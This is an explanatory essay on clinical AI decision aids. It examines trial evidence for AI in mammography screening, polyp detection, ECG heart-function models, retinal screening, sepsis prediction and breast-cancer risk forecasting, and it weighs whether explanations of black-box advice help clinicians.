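|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false alarms and 44.2% fewer readings. This is a strong result for a screening service that is short of radiologists.

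The main outcome in MASAI was interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less good than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, because the new method would save so much work. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

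The AI group had fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily produce a gap that size (p = 0.41), and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. Lund University nevertheless announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

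The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it also needs some care. Both sensitivity figures count interval cancers as misses:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from the uncertain drop in interval cancers.

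The type of extra cancers also matters. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Chance may explain part of the gap. Screening probably found some of the extra cancers more than two years before they would otherwise have come to light. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. This makes overdiagnosis less likely to explain most of the gain but doesn't rule it out.

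MASAI cannot show which part of the new procedure helped, because several parts changed at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw scores and marks, had instructions to recall most of the women in the top 1%, and often worked without a second reader.

Its results also don't give Transpara's own accuracy, but Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version. In those studies, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45% of the interval cancers. Among 10,000 women like those in Norway, 62 would have cancers found at screening and 18 would have interval cancers. A programme that recalled every woman with a score of 10 would recall about 1,000 of them, including about 63 of the 80 with cancer. Sensitivity would be a little under 80%, about the same as Norway's double reading. Specificity would be only 91%, compared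 with 97% for the radiologists, so there would be more than three times as many false alarms.

A score of 10 is thus a poor reason to recall a woman but a good reason to have a second radiologist look at her mammogram. Sorting only requires the software to put most of the cancers in a small group, which it does very well. It meets the accuracy condition for that task, although there is no direct comparison with radiologists, who don't normally rank examinations into tenths. It also meets the explanation condition, because the radiologist learns only that an examination belongs in the top tenth and, at most, where the suspicious areas are.

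### Replacing the second reader

Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis of MASAI, said its results do not support replacing healthcare staff with AI, according to ecancer. Other studies have tested replacing one of the two readers with AI. These studies give the clearest test of accuracy because the software does the same task as a radiologist.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested the software alone on 13,896 past examinations, including 1,254 with cancer. The researchers set its threshold so that its specificity matched the first radiologist's, 97.6%. Its sensitivity was 68.3%, and the radiologist's was 68.6%. The software was very accurate by the standard of a competent clinician doing the same task.

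A program that only equals one radiologist may find far fewer cancers than a screening service that has two radiologists read each mammogram. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covered 257,671 Danish mammograms, reported a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading with arbitration, at almost the same specificity. Such a program can qualify as oracular when it replaces the second reader but not when it replaces both.

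The software alone did better in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many and, according to de Vries and colleagues, recalled 4% fewer women. The 0.98 ratio accounts for missed cancers but not false alarms.

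Replacing a human reader with AI can also create more arbitration work. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Google's software halved the number of human readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one English centre and 22% at another.

The GEMINI study, which de Vries and colleagues published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026, combined a live test with simulations. It ran in the Scottish screening programme in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. Two human readers judged the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with a third settling disagreements, and none of them saw Mia's output. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers then reviewed these mammograms with Mia's outlines on the screen. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

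Routine reading had found 106 cancers, and the extra review found 11 more, an increase of 10.4%. This increase depended on both the AI and the radiologists, because Mia flagged the 11 women and the panel had to recognise them among more than a thousand false alarms. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so the readers had disagreed about them before deciding against a recall.

The panel recorded its reasons for dismissing the other 1,290 flags. In 53.6% of them, the finding had not changed since the woman's earlier mammograms, which this version of Mia did not take into account. In 30.2%, the outlined area had benign features, and in another 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. Some outlines surrounded surgical scars. Mia's output does not include such reasons. The readers usually supplied them quickly, finishing 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds. Nobody yet knows how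 many dismissals were wrong, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not complete.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that letting Mia use earlier mammograms might improve it. But Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 3D examinations in which adding earlier images made no significant difference to a commercial model's AUC of 0.93. Earlier mammograms may be more useful to a radiologist deciding whether a flag is wrong than to the software that raised it.

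On its own, at the threshold used for the extra review, Mia would have recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 4.5% for routine double reading. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating the software before the study, but the hospital lacked the time and the necessary approvals. The threshold was deliberately sensitive because the extra review was meant to catch cancers that two people had missed. Still, a system with that many false alarms is not accurate enough to meet the definition. The same software might meet it at a stricter threshold, so a clinician can't tell from a product's name alone whether it is an oracular system.

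The savings in work come from GEMINI's simulations. In the main one, Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need a recall, and the extra review stayed in place. The simulated service found the same 11 additional cancers, recalled 0.8% fewer women and needed up to 31% fewer readers. The saving fell to 19% when the review panel had three people instead of one. The simulation assumed that first readers would judge mammograms the same way if they knew no second person would check them, which may not be true. Some of the authors were Kheiron employees, but the main analysis took place in a workspace the company could not enter.

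A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), will test both replacement and sorting. Its public registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three procedures. The first is standard double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores the mammogram first, and one expert reads it if the likelihood of cancer is low or two if it is high. A case with a very high score always goes to arbitration.

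The EDITH researchers will count AI as an improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, the approximate gain in MASAI. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. The live part of GEMINI added about five, so a similar result would exceed EDITH's limit. The EDITH researchers will also compare products by randomly assigning one to each centre. This should help show how much earlier results depend on Transpara or Mia in particular.

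EDITH will measure how radiologists perform when working with AI, but a separate accuracy study near the end will run the competing products on mammograms from the trial. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that Cambridge University Hospitals had started recruiting, as the first of 30 sites. Enrolment is expected to last until November 2028, according to the trial's register entry. The first main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so EDITH will take longer to show whether extra detection leads to fewer cancers between screens.

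### Clearing examinations that nobody reads

The Spanish trial AITIC went further than MASAI and let the software clear women without a human reading their mammograms. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba led the trial, which included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

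AITIC had a paired design, with both procedures applied to the same women. In standard reading, two radiologists judged each mammogram independently. In the AI procedure, examinations that Transpara classified as low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because standard reading continued for everyone, two radiologists still read the mammograms that the software cleared.

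The AI procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), an increase that failed the non-inferiority test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, but mistakenly says that this met the test.

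Recalls rose by about seven per 1,000 women, well above EDITH's limit of two. The procedure also found one more cancer per 1,000, so roughly one in seven of the additional recalls detected an additional cancer, about the same yield as the programme's ordinary recalls. A programme might reasonably accept this, but it would have to plan for more women in its assessment clinics. Detection and recalls increased only with 2D mammograms, where recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 3D mammograms, both stayed about the same, and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

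These results come from AI and radiologists working together, and they give little information about whether clearing examinations was safe. Clearing can only reduce the number of recalls and detected cancers, so the increases in both must have come from the remaining third or so of examinations, which radiologists read with AI support. The software could therefore have cleared some cancers that standard reading found, and the overall gain could still be 15.2% if the radiologists found enough additional cancers among the rest.

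The Norwegian study of 13,896 examinations gives some idea of how many cancers a programme might lose this way. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 26 were in examinations that the software scored from 1 to 7. A programme that cleared every examination with those scores would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Yao and Chae report the same percentage from the Norwegian 3D study, for a simulated procedure that reduced human reading by about 70%. In England, 2.7% of the cancers found at screening in 2024/25 would correspond to about 520 women, though the comparison is rough because the populations and screening intervals differ. Better detection in the remaining examinations could more than make up for the loss, but it would benefit different women from those whose cancers were missed.

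A low score is still very accurate in the everyday sense, since nearly all the women who get one are healthy, and it comes with no explanation. Yet clearing examinations does not fully fit the definition of an oracular system, because no clinician receives the advice and decides what to do with it. For the women it clears, the software acts autonomously, as IDx-DR does when it checks photographs of the retina. In AITIC, the same product also served as a decision aid for the other women at the same clinic. EDITH will not test autonomous clearing, and at least one human expert will read every mammogram in the trial.

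## Other clinical systems that fit the definition and some that do not

The senior readers in Aberdeen could usually judge Mia's unexplained flags quickly, because they could check the images themselves.

The definition of an oracular system covers how accurate the advice is and how much explanation comes with it, but not whether the clinician can find out in some other way that the advice is wrong. An answer is checkable if the clinician can test it without knowing the reasons for it, and soon enough for the result to affect what she does. An endoscopist can check a polyp detector by looking at her screen, and a cardiologist can check an ECG model by ordering an ultrasound, but a doctor who receives a five-year cancer forecast has no comparable way to check it.

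Checkability also depends on which answer the system gives. A flag usually leads to a closer look, while an all-clear usually ends the matter.

### Polyp detectors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. A polyp detector analyses the live video. One product, GI Genius, marks areas of the picture with green squares and a short, quiet sound, according to FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*. GI Genius does not classify what it marks. According to the American College of Physicians (2021), the clinician decides whether the marked area contains a suspicious growth, and a laboratory has to make the diagnosis.

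Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, compared another detector, EndoScreener, with seven endoscopists who had each done more than 5,000 colonoscopies. Both judged 464 still images, half of which showed a small polyp. The software found 90.1% of the polyps and the endoscopists found 87.6%. Specificity was 86.6% for the software and 85.4% for the endoscopists. Neither difference was statistically significant.

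That meets the accuracy condition, at least for still images. The software also meets the explanation condition, because it draws the same box around an obvious polyp as around a doubtful one. Polyp detectors are therefore oracular, but the lack of explanation does little harm. An endoscopist who doubts a box moves the camera closer, as she does with suspicious spots she notices herself. She moves on if she sees a fold or a bubble, and if she sees a polyp she can remove it and send it to the laboratory. A sentence about the polyp's colour or raised edge would add little to what she can already see.

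The endoscopists could not take this step in the still-image test, so their 85.4% probably understates how well they do with a camera they can move. The software also ran without a filter that many detectors use to show a box only when a finding persists over several video frames. Lei and colleagues left it out to make the comparison even. *Evaluation efficacy and accuracy of a real-time computer-aided polyp detection system* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 390 patients that tested a different product with such a filter on live video. The software's sensitivity was 95.2% and its specificity 98.4%. One of the paper's listed affiliations is a medical AI company.

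Accurate boxes don't necessarily prevent cancer. In the same trial, doctors found at least one polyp in 67% of patients with the software and 57% without it. For adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancer, the figures were 40.0% and 39.5%. Xu and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but with 195 patients in each group, the difference in adenoma detection is one patient.

Larger collections of trials show better results. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that three products raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 15% to 26%. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten experienced examiners, found no significant gain (34.5% against 32.9%). The American Gastroenterological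 Association makes no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence about cancer itself is very uncertain, according to AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The Hospitalist (2025) reported that a *BMJ* panel recommended against it. The dispute is about whether finding more small polyps helps patients, and explanations for the boxes would not settle it.

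The endoscopist can quickly check only the areas the software marks with a box. If the software misses a polyp, she has to find it without a prompt, and her skill at doing so may weaken if she uses the software every day.

### ECG models for weak heart function

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and widely available, but it does not directly show how well the heart pumps. Doctors measure that with a heart ultrasound, which gives the ejection fraction. This is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat, and 40% or less counts as low.

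Several neural networks now predict a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested one that the Mayo Clinic developed and the company Anumana turned into a product. Its only input is a digital ECG at least ten seconds long. The software computes a continuous score but reports only "positive" or "negative", because the US regulator asked for a two-way result. A clinician therefore can't tell a borderline positive from a strong one.

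The test used records from four American health systems. Of 13,960 patients, 1,096 had a low ejection fraction. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 83.6%, so about 3,040 patients tested positive. About 930 of them had a low ejection fraction, a positive predictive value of 30.5%.

Of the negative results, 98.4% were right, so a negative result lowers a patient's chance of having a weak heart from 7.9% to 1.6%.

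The software gave no result for another 2,040 ECGs, mostly because the recording machine's filter settings were incompatible with it. Counting all of them as errors lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. Anumana paid for the study, and several authors work for the company or could profit from the product. The study's main figures are close to the pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 79% that *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues, 2026) reports across five studies, including this one.

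It is hard to say whether this counts as "very accurate", because cardiologists don't normally estimate ejection fraction from an ECG, so there is no human score to compare it with. For the same reason, the clinician has less to go on than a radiologist who can inspect the tissue inside a mark. A cardiologist can look at the whole ECG and find nothing that explains the result, because the network may be responding to patterns too subtle to see.

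But the cardiologist can order an ultrasound, which measures the ejection fraction directly, so she can discover a false alarm without knowing what caused it. The official US definition of this class of product, given in RegDataLab's *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*, describes it as a basis for further testing and not as a diagnosis.

The number of follow-up scans needed to find one weak heart depends on prevalence. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports positive predictive values of only 4.9% to 6.9% among outpatients, or roughly 14 to 20 scans per case. A clinic short of ultrasound appointments would find explanations somewhat useful for deciding whom to scan first.

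Negative results are a bigger problem. Carter and colleagues suggest that a negative result could justify putting off an ultrasound when nothing else points to heart disease. In their data, about 170 of the 1,096 patients with a low ejection fraction had a negative result, and some of them would have gone without a scan under that policy. The risk of missing disease could be much higher in other groups. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two ECG models on 1,763 women and found sensitivities of 46% and 64%.

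A positive ECG result may be an early warning even when the ultrasound is normal. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* describes an earlier study in which people with a positive ECG result and a normal scan were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. The scan shows that the heart pumps normally today, but the cardiologist still has to decide whether to scan again next year, and she would like to know what the model detected before she decides.

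### LumineticsCore

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas with a specific camera and upload the pictures. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software reports either that it has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months.

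Its accuracy figures all come from one trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and compared the software's results with expert grading of more detailed images. *AI diagnostic system accuracy holds up to industry standards*, published by the software's maker, Digital Diagnostics, gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. For a 2022 clearance, the company ran a newer version on data from the same trial, with a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% (Innolitics, 2022). The newer figures are therefore weak evidence of how the software performs on today's patients.

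In the trial, 23.8% of the participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar people, the software would correctly refer about 208 and refer another 71 unnecessarily. It would miss about 30 and tell them to return in a year.

Digital Diagnostics describes LumineticsCore as modelled on the signs of disease that eye specialists use. A program built that way might be able to list the signs it found, but it returns only one of two categories, so the clinic gets little explanation. LumineticsCore still isn't oracular, because it is autonomous and not a decision aid.

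Whether a result can be checked also depends on how a clinic organises its work. A trained person can read the eye photographs, so a specialist beside the camera could check every result immediately, but clinics use the software so that they don't need a specialist there. A patient with a positive result gets an examination that will reveal a false alarm, while a patient with a negative result may not be examined again until the next screening.

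### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. The model uses data from the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hospitals can choose how to show the score. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner hospital group sorted patients into four risk categories and interrupted staff with alerts only for the top two.

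The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can follow a formula like that if they have it, but this one was proprietary.

Epic's sepsis model also turned out to be inaccurate. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than the developer had reported. Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to label which patients had sepsis, a method that one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the score may have just reflected that suspicion.

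At that point hundreds of hospitals were using a system that had the silence of an oracle without the accuracy.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and ran both versions on the same patients.

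| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when sensitivity is 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better everywhere. Its large collection of decision trees is also harder to follow than a weighted sum. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

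Whether version 2 is very accurate depends on the hospital. At the threshold in the table, it misses 40% of sepsis cases. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours. The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so the same score means different things in different places. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, add that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

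How accurate the model appears also depends on how sepsis is defined. The hospitals ran the model during 198,494 visits with its scores hidden from staff. Those visits included 2,366 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 5,832 under another. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

A nurse or doctor can respond to an alert by examining the patient and ordering blood tests. This is only a partial check, because it shows the patient's condition now and the alert concerns the next several hours. Responding to the alert can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. The four-system study counts a patient as having a suspected infection when doctors take cultures and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, and the patient's organ function is also getting worse, the patient becomes a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues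 acknowledge that this may have affected their results, but they found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small.

### Clairity Breast

Clairity Breast uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer in the next five years. The clinic can give her the result, which is a percentage. The FDA authorised it in 2025, according to BCRF's *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that it analyses the mammogram separately and is not meant to be part of the radiologist's reading. Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, has begun to offer it, and women there can ask for a score at a routine mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

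Most older risk models use facts such as age and family history, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction*. A doctor can check these inputs and notice, for example, that nobody entered a sister's cancer. Clairity Breast instead uses evidence in the image, which the radiologist may already have called normal.

Suppose such a woman gets a score of 4%. An MRI scan might find a cancer that is already there, but a clear scan would not refute a forecast about the next five years. Waiting five years would not show that her score was wrong either, because a correct score of 4% means that four out of 100 women like her will develop breast cancer and 96 will not.

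A percentage like this can only be tested on groups. If *n* women all have a predicted risk *p*, the number who develop cancer should usually fall within

n × p ± 1.96 × √[n × p × (1 − p)]

For 1,000 women with a score of 4%, the range is 28 to 52 cancers. A true risk of 3% or 5% would often give a number in that range, so 1,000 women are too few to tell these risks apart. With 10,000 women, the range is 362 to 438, or about 3.6% to 4.4%, which is precise enough to be useful.

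Passing this test would not be enough, because a program that gave every woman the average risk would pass it too. Clairity Breast counts as very accurate only if its scores also have a high AUC.

Researchers can test the software without waiting by running it on old mammograms and comparing the scores with what happened to the women over the following five years. But those women's treatment and X-ray machines may have been different from today's. Checking current patients' scores takes longer, and the results are harder to interpret because patients and doctors act on the scores. If women with high scores take preventive drugs, fewer of them will develop cancer. If they have extra MRI scans, doctors will find more of their cancers within the five years. Either change may make the scores look more or less accurate than they were.

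### How the systems compare

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Checkability | Oracular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp detectors | High: similar to experienced endoscopists on still images | None: a box | Boxes in seconds; missed polyps only by eye | Yes |
| ECG model (Anumana) | Good for screening, but no human benchmark | None: positive or negative | Positives by ultrasound; negatives often unchecked | Probably |
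| LumineticsCore | Fairly high: 88% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Little: one of two results | Positives by eye examination; negatives after a year | No, it is autonomous |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Low: AUC 0.63 in the 2021 test | Little: proprietary formula | Partly, by examination and blood tests | No, too inaccurate |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Moderate to high, varying by hospital | Little: score from a more complex model | Partly, by examination and blood tests | Borderline |
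| Clairity Breast | Not scored: needs five-year outcomes | Little: a percentage | Only over years and thousands of women | If it proves accurate |

Missing reasons matter most for forecasts like Clairity Breast's, which a clinician cannot check by looking again or ordering a test. If she could, a reason would mainly save her time. Without those options, a reason would be the only information about the particular patient that she could weigh before deciding. For example, she could discount a high score if she learned that it was caused by a scar from an old biopsy.

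That only works if she can judge the reason and it is the real one. If a score depends on a texture that no radiologist has learned to recognise, pointing to the texture won't help her much. Language models that write out reasons for their answers are a particular worry, because those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Negative results from the other systems have the same weakness when nobody follows them up. If a doctor cancels an ultrasound because of a negative ECG result, the patient may come back two years later with heart failure, quite possibly to a different doctor who has no reason to connect it with the software.

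## What explanations of AI advice can and cannot do

The prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk came out of a large research project in the mid-1990s that compared several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to try on patients, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues.

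Their worry came from a program that learned rules from the records. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one was that asthma lowers the risk of dying. According to *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, the pattern was real but reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma usually received.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without any information about asthma, but they couldn't list the other patterns the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt treatment and therefore looked low-risk in the records, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could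 correct it by changing one weight.

They were right to suspect that there was more. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on some of the project's records. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as low-risk, probably because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these conditions. Nobody had noticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning program happened to have no rules about them. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned.

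To discover the error, someone had to read the rule and also know how hospitals treated people with asthma, which the model had no data about. The researchers who caught the error were examining a whole model before anyone used it, which is a very different job from judging one piece of advice about one patient.

### How explanations are made

The newer model in the pneumonia study is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its calculation directly. It has a graph for each feature of the patient, such as age or temperature, and a few extra graphs for pairs of features. To make a prediction, it reads a value off each graph, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

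total = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of dying. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, whose other features added nothing, would have a total of about −0.85, or a 30% risk. A doctor can see what each feature contributed. An expert can also edit the model, for instance by setting the asthma graph to zero. The edited model would probably do slightly worse on the old records, in which people with asthma did die less often, but it would be safer to use.

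The graphs leave out causes. The asthma graph shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, but not that intensive care was the reason. Some graphs mainly reflect how staff kept records. For 91% of the patients, the heart rate in the data was 0, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the graph shows a risk for that range even though the model had no data there. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It had more than 4,000 graphs, too many for anyone to read, so the team displayed the largest contributions to each patient's prediction. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, mostly because of the patient's many previous hospital stays. That explanation is faithful to the model, but it gives a doctor little idea of what to do.

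Images are harder to handle this way because a single pixel means nothing. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, describe a partial solution for early diabetic retinopathy. Their network divides a photograph of the retina into overlapping squares, each 33 pixels wide, and scores every square separately for signs of disease. The average of these scores determines the result. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

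loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the squares' scores)

The penalty pushes most scores towards zero, so only a few squares matter. A map of the scores is therefore a step in the calculation, and a doctor who looks at it can be sure where the evidence came from. She still can't see why a square got a high score, because a deep network produced the score. The design suits a disease that begins with tiny separate spots, but it works less well when damage covers much of the retina. A mammogram reader built like this could not compare the left breast with the right.

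Most heat maps have a weaker link to the calculation, because separate software produces them from an ordinary network after it has given its answer. The network's last layers turn the image into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how much the score would rise if the values in each grid rose, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and lays the result over the image as colour.

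The colour in a heat map shows roughly where the network responded, but not what it responded to. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think it made sense.

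For models that use numbers from a patient's record, software can list how much each feature seems to have mattered. One method is to train a simple model to imitate the black box, then display the simple model's feature weights. Rudin objects that an imitation which agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even when the two models agree closely, they may use different features. Her example is a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, based on age and criminal record. An imitation might match it well by using race, which is correlated with both. The imitation's weights would then show race as a factor, although the program never used it.

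Another approach is to show similar past cases. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the software finds the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. Doctors are used to comparing cases, but they have to guess which features the match is based on. The selection can also be one-sided. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that retrieved only images with the diagnosis it had predicted. If it mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, it displayed three real melanomas as support.

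The newest kind of explanation is text from a language model. Sometimes the same model also makes the diagnosis, but in the skin study an image network made it, and the researchers asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, to explain it. GPT-4V had no access to the network's calculation. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

### The case against explaining black boxes

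Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect lives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that people may use a black box for such a decision only after proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. In practice, this would rule out nearly all black boxes for these decisions.

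She illustrates another argument with judges, but it also fits radiology well. Decision-makers often know things that the model doesn't. A radiologist may know that a patient's sister had breast cancer. If the radiologist can't tell whether the software's score already reflects something related to that, she doesn't know whether to raise her own estimate.

Much depends on how much accuracy hospitals would lose by using readable models. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. The results on the pneumonia records support her view, since the readable model with graphs had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

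For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains but thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing them. The retinopathy network comes close to this. On its main test set, it classified 90.6% of images correctly, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary network. Djoumessi and colleagues call the two comparable. But its AUC was 0.904 against 0.935, and its sensitivity was 71% against 77%, so the ordinary network found about six more cases in every 100 people with the disease, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. On ten other sets of images, neither network was consistently better. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this counts as "similar accuracy", which would decide which network a hospital could use under Rudin's rule.

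Her most general argument seems too strong. She writes that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and would make the model unnecessary. But an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. Suppose an engineer digitally removes a cluster of calcium specks from a mammogram and the score falls from 92 to 15. "Without the specks, the score would have been 15" is a true statement about how the software works, and it's much shorter than the software. It's still limited, because it doesn't show what about the specks mattered, and an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data.

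Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations. Many FDA-cleared AI devices are black boxes, so requiring an explanation from every device would, for now, mean adding after-the-fact explanations to these. In a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), Babic and colleagues call the benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" because the software generates reasons "which are not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions".

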